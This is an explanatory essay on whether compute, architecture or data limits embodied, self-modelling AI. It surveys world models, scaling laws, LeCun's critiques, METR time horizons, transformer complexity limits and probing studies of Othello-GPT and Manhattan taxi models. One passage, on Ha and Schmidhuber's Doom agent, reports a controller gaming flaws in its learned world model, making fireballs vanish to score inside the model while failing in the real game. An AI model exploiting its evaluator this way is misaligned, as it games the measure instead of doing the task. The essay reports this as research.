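# Does compute or architecture limit AI that senses, acts and models itself?

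## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which developers have extended to handle images, sound and video and to operate software and robots. AI researchers disagree about whether this line of development leads to machines that can perceive their surroundings, act in them and keep track of themselves. Some expect it mainly takes more computing power and engineering. Others think the obstacle is the design of language models, and a third group thinks it is a lack of data about the physical world. The dispute is hard to settle as a whole because such a machine has several parts, and each may face a different limit.

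### The loop, the world model and the self-model

Suppose a household robot with one arm and a camera has to carry a half-full mug from the kitchen table to the sink. The robot records a camera frame and reads the positions of its joints. It combines these with earlier readings into an internal state, which is its estimate of where the mug is, which way the handle points and roughly how much coffee is left. It then predicts the results of various movements (lifting the mug too fast would spill the coffee), picks one and carries it out. The next frame shows the mug two centimetres to the left of where it should be, so the robot corrects its estimate and repeats the cycle. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, also uses a mug to explain what chatbots cannot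 do. He says that picking one up involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup.

The robot needs an estimate because no camera shows everything. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, traces the loop to textbooks on reinforcement learning. In this branch of AI, a system learns from rewards, and the loop is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent's actions change the state of the world, but its observations show only part of that state.

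A world model is the predicting part of the loop. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, or p(next state | current state, action). The paper separates it from the policy, which chooses the action. To predict more than one step ahead, a system feeds each prediction back in as the next input. This produces a rollout, in which errors carry forward from step to step. The paper therefore holds rollouts to a higher standard than single predictions. They must stay coherent over many steps, change in the right direction when the action changes, and obey the rules of the setting, such as the laws of physics in a kitchen.

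A self-model is the part of the prediction that concerns the robot itself: its body (how far the arm reaches), its abilities (whether the gripper can hold a wet mug) and its internal state (how certain the estimate of the mug's position is). The robot needs one even to interpret its camera, because the picture shifts both when the camera moves and when something in the kitchen moves. To tell the two apart, the robot has to predict what its own movement should have changed and attribute the rest to other causes. Biologists call the self-caused part reafference. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) takes the idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and suggests a simple method for language agents (language models that pursue goals over many steps), which is to keep a list of the changes the agent's actions caused. That is plausible in software, where each action returns a clear result.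 In the kitchen, the gripper and a bumped table can move the mug at the same moment, so the robot can't list what it caused without a prediction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the ability to tell self-caused changes from others as the core of embodiment, ahead of having a physical body, and rates the robots and virtual avatars that have some version of it as weak or uncertain candidates for having it in the way animals do.

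### A small working example

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a complete version of the loop for a car-racing video game. Their agent had three parts. An encoder with about 4.3 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compressed each frame into 32 values. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory, learned to predict the next 32 values from the current ones, the action and its memory. A controller with only 867 parameters turned the compressed frame and the memory into steering, acceleration and braking. The encoder and the recurrent network learned from 10,000 runs of an agent that acted at random, and only the controller was trained on the game's score.

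With the encoder alone, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, averaging 632 points over 100 trials. A larger controller raised the average to 788. Giving the small controller the recurrent network's memory raised it to 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The gain therefore came from features that carry information about the future, and a larger controller could not replace them.

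Ha and Schmidhuber trained the driver in the real game, with the world model supplying features, although popular accounts, among them 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), an overview in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describe the car as practising in a dream world of its own. Their second agent did practise entirely inside its model. It learned to dodge fireballs in a version of the shooting game Doom, then survived about 1,100 time steps in the real game, where 750 count as a solution. This experiment also revealed a problem that world models have had since. When the researchers removed nearly all randomness from the model, its monsters stopped firing. A controller trained there scored 2,086 inside the model and 193 in the real game, slightly below random play. In other runs the controller found movements that made half-formed fireballs vanish. Putting randomness back into the predictions made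 such tricks harder to find, and the agent that survived about 1,100 steps was trained this way.

Researchers now also use "world model" for many other things. World Labs sorts the field by output. A renderer produces pixels for people to look at, a simulator produces a state (geometry, physical properties, motion) that other programs can compute with, and a planner produces actions. Given a cup on a table, a renderer would show it from any angle, a simulator would compute what happens when it is pushed, and a planner would produce the hand movement that picks it up. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory objects that sorting by output leaves the internal model undefined, since one internal model could supply all three outputs. World Labs partly agrees, and calls the three categories projections of a single understanding.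 The division is still a useful warning, because a renderer's city can look flawless from a drone and fail as a simulation when someone tries to drive through it. Some planners also map camera images straight to movements, so they need not contain a separate world model under the narrower definition by state and action.

### Three meanings of "architecture"

Most of the systems in dispute share one kind of network, the transformer. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words, patches of an image or other small units, and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, the network computes how relevant other tokens are to each token and mixes in their information accordingly, a step called attention. A language model ends by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.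 To write, the system picks a token, appends it and repeats. This procedure doesn't require words. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers of almost identical design on images, video and mathematics problems by turning each into tokens, with 256 tokens for each video frame.

"The architecture of language models" can therefore refer to three things. The first is the network type, such as a transformer or recurrent network. The second is the training objective, which is what the network learns to predict, such as the next token or the features (the internal numerical description) of a hidden part of a video. The third is the system design, which is how the parts connect. One network may do everything, or separate modules may handle memory, prediction and choice of action. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent differs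 from a language model in all three.

"Architecture" can refer to a system's design or, more loosely, to its training objective. JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, has the word in its name, but it differs from a video generator mainly in its objective, which is to predict features instead of pixels. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) says that the two approaches differ in how they learn, and shortly afterwards calls the differences architectural. System design and objective can also depend on each other. *PAN* (2025), which presents a world model for long simulations, keeps that model separate from the agent that consults it because the world model has to be trained on prediction error and the agent on rewards.

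The training objective also doesn't determine what a trained network contains. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) compares training with evolution, which selects only for fitness and yet produced eyes and wings. Similarly, a network that learns to predict conversations about the New York subway would do better with an internal model of the subway. So the fact that a language model is trained to predict the next token doesn't show that it lacks a world model.

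### Telling the limits apart

The same test applies to every part of the loop. Compute limits a part if its results keep improving as compute grows while the design and data stay fixed. Architecture limits it if the results flatten too early and a changed design does better with equal compute. Data limits it if the results flatten and more or different data makes them improve again. Suppose a video model keeps predicting that the mug will slide through the edge of a tray. If the error becomes rarer with ten times the training compute, and rarer again with another tenfold increase, compute was the limit. If the error rate stops falling, and a model with a different objective makes fewer such errors with the same footage and compute, the objective was the limit. If footage of collisions fixes the original model, data was the limit.

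Flattening has a standard mathematical form, the scaling law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, the average error of the model's predictions, and C is the training compute. A and a are positive constants that researchers fit to their measurements. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E, the irreducible error. For one set of video models, Henighan and colleagues fitted an E of 0.95 and an exponent a of 0.14. With that exponent, ten times as much compute removes about 28 percent of the error above E, and halving the error above E takes about 140 times as much compute.

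Part of the floor comes from unpredictability in the data. After the words "the mug is on the", several continuations are possible, so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong. Henighan and colleagues identify E with this randomness, but only on the assumption that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the data exactly. If it could not, E also includes whatever the design fails to capture. A single curve cannot separate the two, but comparing it with the curve of a second design trained on the same data can.

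The floor also depends on how much of the past a model can use. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes this using entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the next token, which cannot rise as the preceding context lengthens. If someone put the mug behind a cereal box a minute ago, a predictor with two seconds of memory has to guess where it is, while one with two minutes may not. The floor is therefore "irreducible" only for a given design and given data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates this floor, the level at which each curve would flatten, and uses it to measure how well a training method would do with unlimited compute.

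But a flat loss curve is weaker evidence than it looks. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to recognise objects, larger models were still more accurate, even where the original loss had nearly reached its floor. The last small gains in prediction apparently still carried useful information. Losses are also hard to compare across objectives, because pixel errors and feature errors have different units. For a robot, it is often fairer to compare success at a task, such as the share of mugs it gets to the sink.

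### Who expects which limit

The compute view holds that present designs will keep improving as developers enlarge them. Yu Kaicheng, who directs a world-model research centre at Westlake University, told 科技日报 that continued scaling is sure to produce a breakthrough in physical AI. The architecture view holds that the designs themselves have to change. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026) quotes the view's best-known advocate, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, as calling the design of architectures and learning paradigms for world models the main obstacle to progress in AI. The data view, which the Shanghai team states most bluntly, holds that the diversity of physical experience in the training data sets a limit that neither architecture nor compute can raise.

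The Shanghai team claims more in its premise than the wording supports. The premise applies "at a fixed architecture and compute budget", and a comparison that holds the architecture fixed cannot show that a different one would fail to raise the ceiling. Zhu Jun, founder of the video-model company Shengshu Technology, says in 科技日报's overview that internet video is plentiful but recordings of robot actions are scarce, so the video can drown out the action data in a simple unified network. His company designed its own network to prevent this, so a shortage of data can be a reason to change the architecture. The survey *World Models* (2026) leaves the question open, listing architecture, training objective and choice of data as possible routes to a model that captures causes instead of correlations.

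Chalmers gave a more careful version of the engineering view in 2023, when he asked what language models lack that consciousness might require. He listed biology, senses and a body, world models and self-models, recurrent processing, a global workspace (a central store that makes information available to all parts of a system), and unified agency. He gave current models less than a 10 percent chance of being conscious. But he judged every item except perhaps biology to be a temporary obstacle, because researchers extending language models were already working on each and had simple examples of most. He thought it reasonable to give sophisticated systems with all the non-biological properties a better than 50 percent chance of existing within a decade. He separately estimated a chance of at least 50 percent that such systems would be conscious. He warned against taking the figures too seriously.

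Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) reached a similar position by another route in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They drew up a checklist of properties, or indicators, from scientific theories of consciousness (14, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, 2026) and compared existing systems with it. They concluded that no current system was conscious and that there were "no obvious technical barriers" to building systems that satisfy the indicators. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) repeats the finding for current AI architectures and methods. Simon and Long (2023) explain in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* that the group found no single indicator out of reach, but did not show how to build a system that meets them all or identify one that does.

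Neither work supports the idea that compute alone is enough. Simon and Long report that transformer language models fail the indicators for recurrent processing and for a global workspace. Chalmers counts the lack of these two features, along with the lack of unified agency, as perhaps the strongest objections to consciousness in current models. His remedies include recurrent networks and added memory, which change the network type and system design. His optimism also assumes that simple examples can be developed into robust systems, which won't happen if a part stops improving before then. An indicator shows whether a system has a workspace or a self-model, but not whether the self-model is accurate enough for the system to carry a mug of coffee without spilling it.

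## Arguments that language models have the wrong design

Several separate arguments support the view that language models need a different design. The best known is from LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. He later co-founded AMI Labs, which builds world models, so he has both a commercial and a scientific stake in the answer.

### Errors that add up

In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that a language model's answers must go wrong as they get longer. The system never takes back a token it has written. Suppose each token has a probability e of leading the answer away from everything that would count as correct. Suppose also that e is the same for every token, whatever came before, and that an answer never recovers from an error. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

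P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, the probability falls below one half at the 69th token, to about 0.37 at 100 tokens and about 0.00004 at 1,000. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require giving up token-by-token generation. His objection is therefore to the system design, specifically the loop that appends each output to the input. It would apply equally to a recurrent network in the same loop, but not to a transformer that revised a whole draft at once.

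The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions behind it are doubtful. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word or a closing bracket, are almost certain. If a 1,000-token answer contains only 20 real decisions, each with a 1 percent risk of error, it is correct 82 percent of the time. A model can also correct its errors. If it writes a faulty line of code, it can run the code, read the error message and change the line. If the system repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate per token drops from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and the success rate at 1,000 tokens rises to 90 percent.

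METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023.

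Suppose a 27-hour task takes a model a million tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration. To succeed half the time without corrections, the model would need an error rate of at most about seven in ten million tokens. Either its errors are that rare or the system corrects most of them. In both cases the strong form of LeCun's argument fails, because generating text token by token doesn't in itself keep the error rate too high for long tasks.

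Success rates still fall as tasks get longer, but more slowly than the formula predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. In October, they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, reducing 46 percent to 21 percent. In March, the rates were 23 and 13 percent, whereas squaring 23 percent gives 5 percent. This comparison is rough because longer tasks may also involve different kinds of work, and success rates vary widely between them. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for serving models.

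Time horizons also have weaknesses. The 12-hour figure in Lee's article has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the length by ten. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that horizons are much shorter on real work, and that the gap is especially clear at an 80 percent success rate. METR's longest horizons also come from tasks with checkable answers, where a model can most easily find its own mistakes. Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models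 designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These objections lower the estimate of what agents can do, but the formula still fails, because with e anywhere near 1 percent, even a 35 percent success rate on tasks of four to eight hours would be impossible.

World models compound errors too. In *World Models*, an April 2026 lecture at Brown University that shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, LeCun describes a planner that itself relies on rollouts. If each step adds a small error ε and multiplies the existing error by k, the total after 50 steps is about 10ε when k is 0.9 and about 1,160ε when k is 1.1. Errors shrink in predictions of a marble rolling in a bowl, which ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and grow in predictions of a mug teetering on the edge of a table.

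LeCun proposes making long predictions with a hierarchy, in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. A robot can also look again and replan after each movement. A language agent that runs its code and reads the result does much the same, so compounding errors aren't a reason to prefer one design over the other. Both designs depend on how often they get feedback and whether it arrives in time to prevent a mistake, such as dropping a mug.

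### Tokens and continuous data

Text is convenient to predict because a model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, even if there are 100,000 of them. It can't do the same for video, because nobody can list all possible next frames. One early approach made the network output a single frame and penalised the squared difference between its pixels and the real ones. The output that minimises this penalty is the average of all possible outcomes. If a mug is equally likely to tip left or right, the best prediction is a faint mug on both sides. LeCun's *World Models* cites blurred predictions in research from 2016, and concludes that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data.

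Taken literally, LeCun's claim is false. The blur comes from averaging, and tokens are one way to avoid it. Once a frame is a sequence of tokens, the model can sample the first, take it as given and predict the next. If it has drawn the top of the mug leaning left, it can draw the rest to match. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps, also settle on one outcome, which varies with the noise. LeCun's lecture includes diffusion among the methods that can represent a range of futures, though he says they need extra constraints in training. Henighan and colleagues had already trained ordinary transformers on video tokens in 2020. The technology site VentureBeat reports that Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates interactive scenes at 24 frames per second with consistent physics, and that Waymo built a world model on top of it to train its self-driving cars.

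A more defensible version of the argument is that video generators use too much compute on details that an agent doesn't need. They have to produce the grain of the table and every ripple in the coffee, most of which do not matter for carrying the mug. LeCun prefers JEPA models because they can leave such details out. VentureBeat reports that this approach needs fewer training examples and responds faster, while generating every pixel takes a great deal of compute. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, criticizes Genie 3 because agents can stay in its worlds for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping. Those limits could come from compute, recordings of actions or the training objective. Even if predicting features clearly worked better than generating pixels, that would be evidence against one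 training objective rather than against the transformer, because JEPA models commonly use transformers too.

LeCun also compares quantities of data. He estimates that a large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry roughly one byte per second, for a total of 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. He concludes that the child has seen more data than the model. This comparison supports training on video, which a transformer can do. It also treats all bytes as equal, although one second of looking at a quiet kitchen adds very little information to the second before. People upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, by LeCun's own figure. If something is missing from the training data, it is more likely the child's own actions and their results than the volume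 of images.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

For a given length of context, a transformer does the same amount of arithmetic for an easy token as for a hard one. It also has a fixed number of layers, so one pass allows only a fixed number of steps in sequence. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They proved that circuits in a class called TC0 can reproduce anything such a transformer computes in one pass. A TC0 circuit can grow wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper. It can count, add and multiply long numbers, because much of that work can happen in parallel.

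Tracking something through many changes is harder to do in parallel. Suppose a coin lies under one of five cups, and a text lists n rearrangements of the cups. To find where the coin ends up, a reader would normally follow the rearrangements in order. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1, which complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, is larger than TC0. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the puzzle in one pass for every n. But in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of n, so doubling the list requires only a constant number of additional layers.

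Language models can also get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps. Each token the model writes triggers another pass through all the layers, and the new pass can read what the earlier ones produced. In the cups example, the model writes the new arrangement after each change, so each pass has to apply only one rearrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that the gain depends on how many steps the model can write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the input length, transformers with a small change to their normalisation can track any system with a fixed number of possible states, including the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are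 those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These proofs concern what some setting of the weights could compute. They do not show that training will find that setting, and they reveal little about any particular length. For example, a large model may handle 50 rearrangements in one pass but fail at 5,000. Written steps also take time, which a robot holding a tilting mug may not have, and each step is another chance for the kind of error LeCun describes.

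This is the argument that bears most directly on the type of network. A classical recurrent network updates its memory at every token, so it can follow the cups in a single reading, but these sequential updates also make it slow to train. Newer recurrent designs called state-space models train faster by computing in parallel. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that widely used versions are, like transformers, limited to TC0. The limit thus comes partly from the parallel computation that made very large training runs practical. Letting a transformer write out its steps removes much of the limit by changing the system's design without changing the network.

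### Imitation without consequences

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models mimic what people say instead of modelling the world. This limits their ability to learn from experience and adjust to change, VentureBeat reports. Sutton thinks intelligence needs a goal, and that predicting the next token doesn't count as one because the prediction doesn't change the world. A model trained on text learns what a person would say about lifting a wet mug, but it doesn't learn to grip harder by dropping one.

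This is a fair description of the first stage of training. Developers now add a second stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and a program checks the results. If the model passes three of ten attempts at a problem, the average reward is 0.3. In a simple version of the method, training then raises the probability of each successful attempt with a weight of 0.7 and lowers that of each failed attempt with a weight of 0.3. The model thus learns from its own attempts and can come to favour a solution that no person wrote down. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

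So Sutton's argument holds for parts of how developers build language models today, but not for language models as such. Most of what a model knows still comes from human text. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. And in the usual design, the weights stop changing once training ends. An agent that drops a mug can keep notes on what went wrong and read them later, but its weights stay the same. The first two problems concern the training objective and the supply of tasks with a reward. The third concerns the system design, and more compute for the same frozen model would not solve it.

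Systems that learn from experience don't necessarily learn quickly, either. According to Transformer, Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, while a learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence. AlphaZero, the game-playing program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess without any human games, but it could play millions of games against itself under rules its designers gave it. A system learning to work in a kitchen has no such set of rules, and its mistakes can break things.

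The critics also disagree about what should replace language models. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, has raised over $1 billion for a company built on reinforcement learning. LeCun's *World Models* recommends replacing reinforcement learning with planning based on a world model, except when adjusting the system after a plan fails. Both sides think imitating text is the wrong foundation, but evidence against language models does not show which replacement would work.

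### Organisation that scale might not supply

A more philosophical argument starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what it does in a system and not on the material that does it. Functionalism usually encourages people who hope to build minds from silicon, but *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) uses it to warn against relying on scale. If the material doesn't matter, a mind depends on its causal organisation, meaning which parts affect which, in what order and through what kind of memory. Making a transformer larger adds more of the same parts, so on this view it would not add a gate that selects actions or a store that protects information from interference if the design lacked them.

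Seol, an independent researcher, supports this with anatomy. Regions of the cortex differ in their layers and cell types, whereas AI developers use nearly the same transformer block for words, image patches and sound. He thinks the block resembles the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, more than a general-purpose cortex. He also rejects the common reply that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, already have this variety. The subnetworks learn different weights but usually have identical structure, so he regards them as clones. He objects to both the network type and the system design, and proposes separate modules for vision, hearing, episodic memory, working memory and control of action.

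This argument is weakest where it infers uniform organisation from uniform parts. A computer's memory consists of millions of nearly identical cells, but the computer can run a chess program or a spreadsheet, which have very different causal organisation. Training can likewise create organisation within a uniform network, because the weights determine which information reaches which computation. For example, a small transformer trained only on Othello moves formed an internal representation of the board. If a function depends on organisation rather than material, the learned weights may provide that organisation even if the architecture does not.

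One of Seol's own examples weakens his inference. He recounts a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor with about 3,510 transistors whose connections are all known. The methods found patterns but did not show how the chip processes information. Seol concludes that a wiring diagram does not reveal what a system computes. By the same reasoning, a diagram of repeated transformer blocks cannot show that a trained model lacks a particular function.

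Seol's claim about efficiency is stronger. Convolutional networks, which build in the assumption that nearby pixels are related, reached strong image recognition with a fraction of the data that later designs needed. So a structure suited to its task can save data, even if a uniform network could eventually learn the same thing. That could make such a structure the better practical choice for a household robot, whose training data are scarce. Seol's case would be much stronger if a system built from his modules beat a transformer given the same data and compute.

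### What a general agent must contain

LeCun's *World Models* distinguishes two ways to build an agent. One maps a situation straight to an action, with no way to predict the result, and LeCun places today's language agents in this group. The other uses a world model to search for actions that will achieve a goal. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that even an agent of the first kind must contain a world model if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

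The theorem assumes a simple environment with finitely many states and fixed rules. The agent sees the full state, always has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. It is a policy that picks each action, without randomness, based on its goal and the history so far. Goals can be sequences of sub-goals ("clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger") or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

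The proof extracts the world model by asking the agent to choose between bets. Suppose we want to know the probability p that a gripper lifts a wet mug on one attempt. We give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways: make 100 attempts of which at most r succeed, or make 100 attempts of which more than r succeed. Its first action commits it to one of them. If p is 0.8, a perfect agent picks "more than r" while r is small and switches to "at most r" when r reaches about 80, the median number of successes. Whoever watches the agent can read off the estimate, 80 out of 100. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, but a limit on its failure rate also limits how far off the switch can be. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the complete transition model, with an error of at most

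|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.8, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.06. With a failure rate of 0.9 and a depth of 10,001, it is at most about 0.02. An agent that usually fails at very long goals, but reaches a tenth of the best possible success rate, must therefore have learned a great deal about its environment. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large relative to a very small p, so an agent can be competent without knowing, for example, how often a mug's handle snaps off.

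Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. A second theorem shows that an agent needs no world model if it cares only about the result of its next action. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, and its choices need not reveal the probabilities.

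Language models don't fit the original setting well, since they usually choose their outputs partly at random and rarely see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both cases. For agents that act at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, and the guarantee on the recovered model is looser. The other assumptions still exclude environments where some actions can't be undone, such as most kitchens, where a mug can be smashed.

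The theorem supports one part of LeCun's position, which is that an agent able to pursue many long goals needs a model of how its actions change the world. But it gives no reason to think that language models lack one. The proof makes no assumption about network type, training objective or system design, so it applies to a transformer trained on text if that transformer is competent enough. The two sides disagree about whether it is. METR's results suggest that language agents handle many long goals in software, but nobody has shown that they meet the theorem's condition even there, and the results don't cover handling physical objects such as mugs. If language agents failed to meet the condition, that would not show that they lack a world model, because an agent can have a good one and still plan badly with it, as Richens and colleagues point out.

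The theorem also leaves open whether the agent uses the model. The agent's choices encode the transition probabilities, but it may never predict a future state before acting, so LeCun could accept the result and still want a system that plans explicitly. Richens and colleagues see the theorem as a reason to build world models directly, since an agent has to learn one anyway. That is a reasonable engineering preference, although the proof does not show that building one directly takes less data or compute. Either way, the agent's competence is limited by what it has been able to learn about its environment. Where it cannot learn an accurate model in advance, Richens and colleagues expect it to have to keep learning as it acts, at whatever speed the environment allows.

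## Tests for world models inside language models

Researchers can also look for a world model inside a particular network. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact about the world from the network's features, such as whether a mug is in the sink. If the probe succeeds, the features carry that information, though the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can intervene by altering the features until the probe reads something else, then checking whether the network's output changes to match. They can also run a transfer test, which gives the network a new task that depends on the same facts. A network that has a world model and uses it should need only a few examples to learn the task.

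### Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used probes and interventions on a transformer that had learned the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. The network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and received only lists of moves such as "A4", without a board or rules. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top-ranked move was illegal in only 0.01 percent of positions. A copy trained without any games beginning with C5, one of the four possible openings, had an error rate of only 0.02 percent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

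A linear probe, which can only add up weighted features, misclassified more than 20 percent of the squares. A small neural network used as a probe misclassified 1.7 percent in the best layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. The researchers then altered the trained model's features in 2,000 positions so that the probe classified one square differently. Half of these positions could never arise in legal play. After the intervention, the model's predicted moves differed from the legal moves on the altered board by about 0.1 per position, compared with about 2.6 without it. Othello-GPT therefore represented the board and used that representation to choose moves.

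The linear probe failed partly because researchers trained it to label each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board well if it instead labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move. A failed probe is thus weak evidence that a network lacks a world model, since the network may represent the world in terms the researchers did not try.

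### A street map that looked incoherent

Legal moves are weak evidence that a network has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until a board 1,000 rows high is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

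Their own tests use longer sequences. If two taxi routes have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both, so a model with a correct map should accept the same ones for each. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on rides through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, northwest". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks.

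Both models predicted legal turns almost perfectly, and a probe read the current intersection correctly more than 90 percent of the time. But on the same-intersection test, where a perfect score is 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. Without detours, 99 percent of the shortest-route model's rides were valid, but this dropped to 6 percent when the researchers replaced a tenth of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The random-walk model was more robust, with 93 percent of rides valid when they replaced half its turns and 51 percent when they replaced three quarters. Yet a map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map.

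Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. Their probe identified 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also "teleported" the taxi by replacing the features for its current intersection with those for another one next to the destination. In 200 test scenes, the model then chose the correct final turn 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when they inserted the features of a random intersection. A separate part of the representation indicated the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

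The model had trouble keeping track of the taxi's position on this map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of features. When the signal for the true position weakens, a similar pattern can become stronger, and the model picks a turn that would be legal at another intersection. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their goal, which were common in the tests but almost absent from the training data. In 146 pairs of routes from the same-intersection test, the probe always showed that the model had placed both routes at the correct intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Strengthening the position signal after every turn raised the score on that test from 0.52 to 0.69. The remaining gap means that Vafa and colleagues found a real weakness, but they were wrong to infer that the map itself was incoherent.

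Beckmann and colleagues also compared models with different data, sizes and objectives:

| Training data | Layers × width | Objective | Intersections read reliably | Streets recovered | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-shortest routes | 48 × 1,600 | Next token | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 48 × 1,600 | Next token | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks | 48 × 384 | Next token | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
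| Random walks | 48 × 384 | Next token and next features | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

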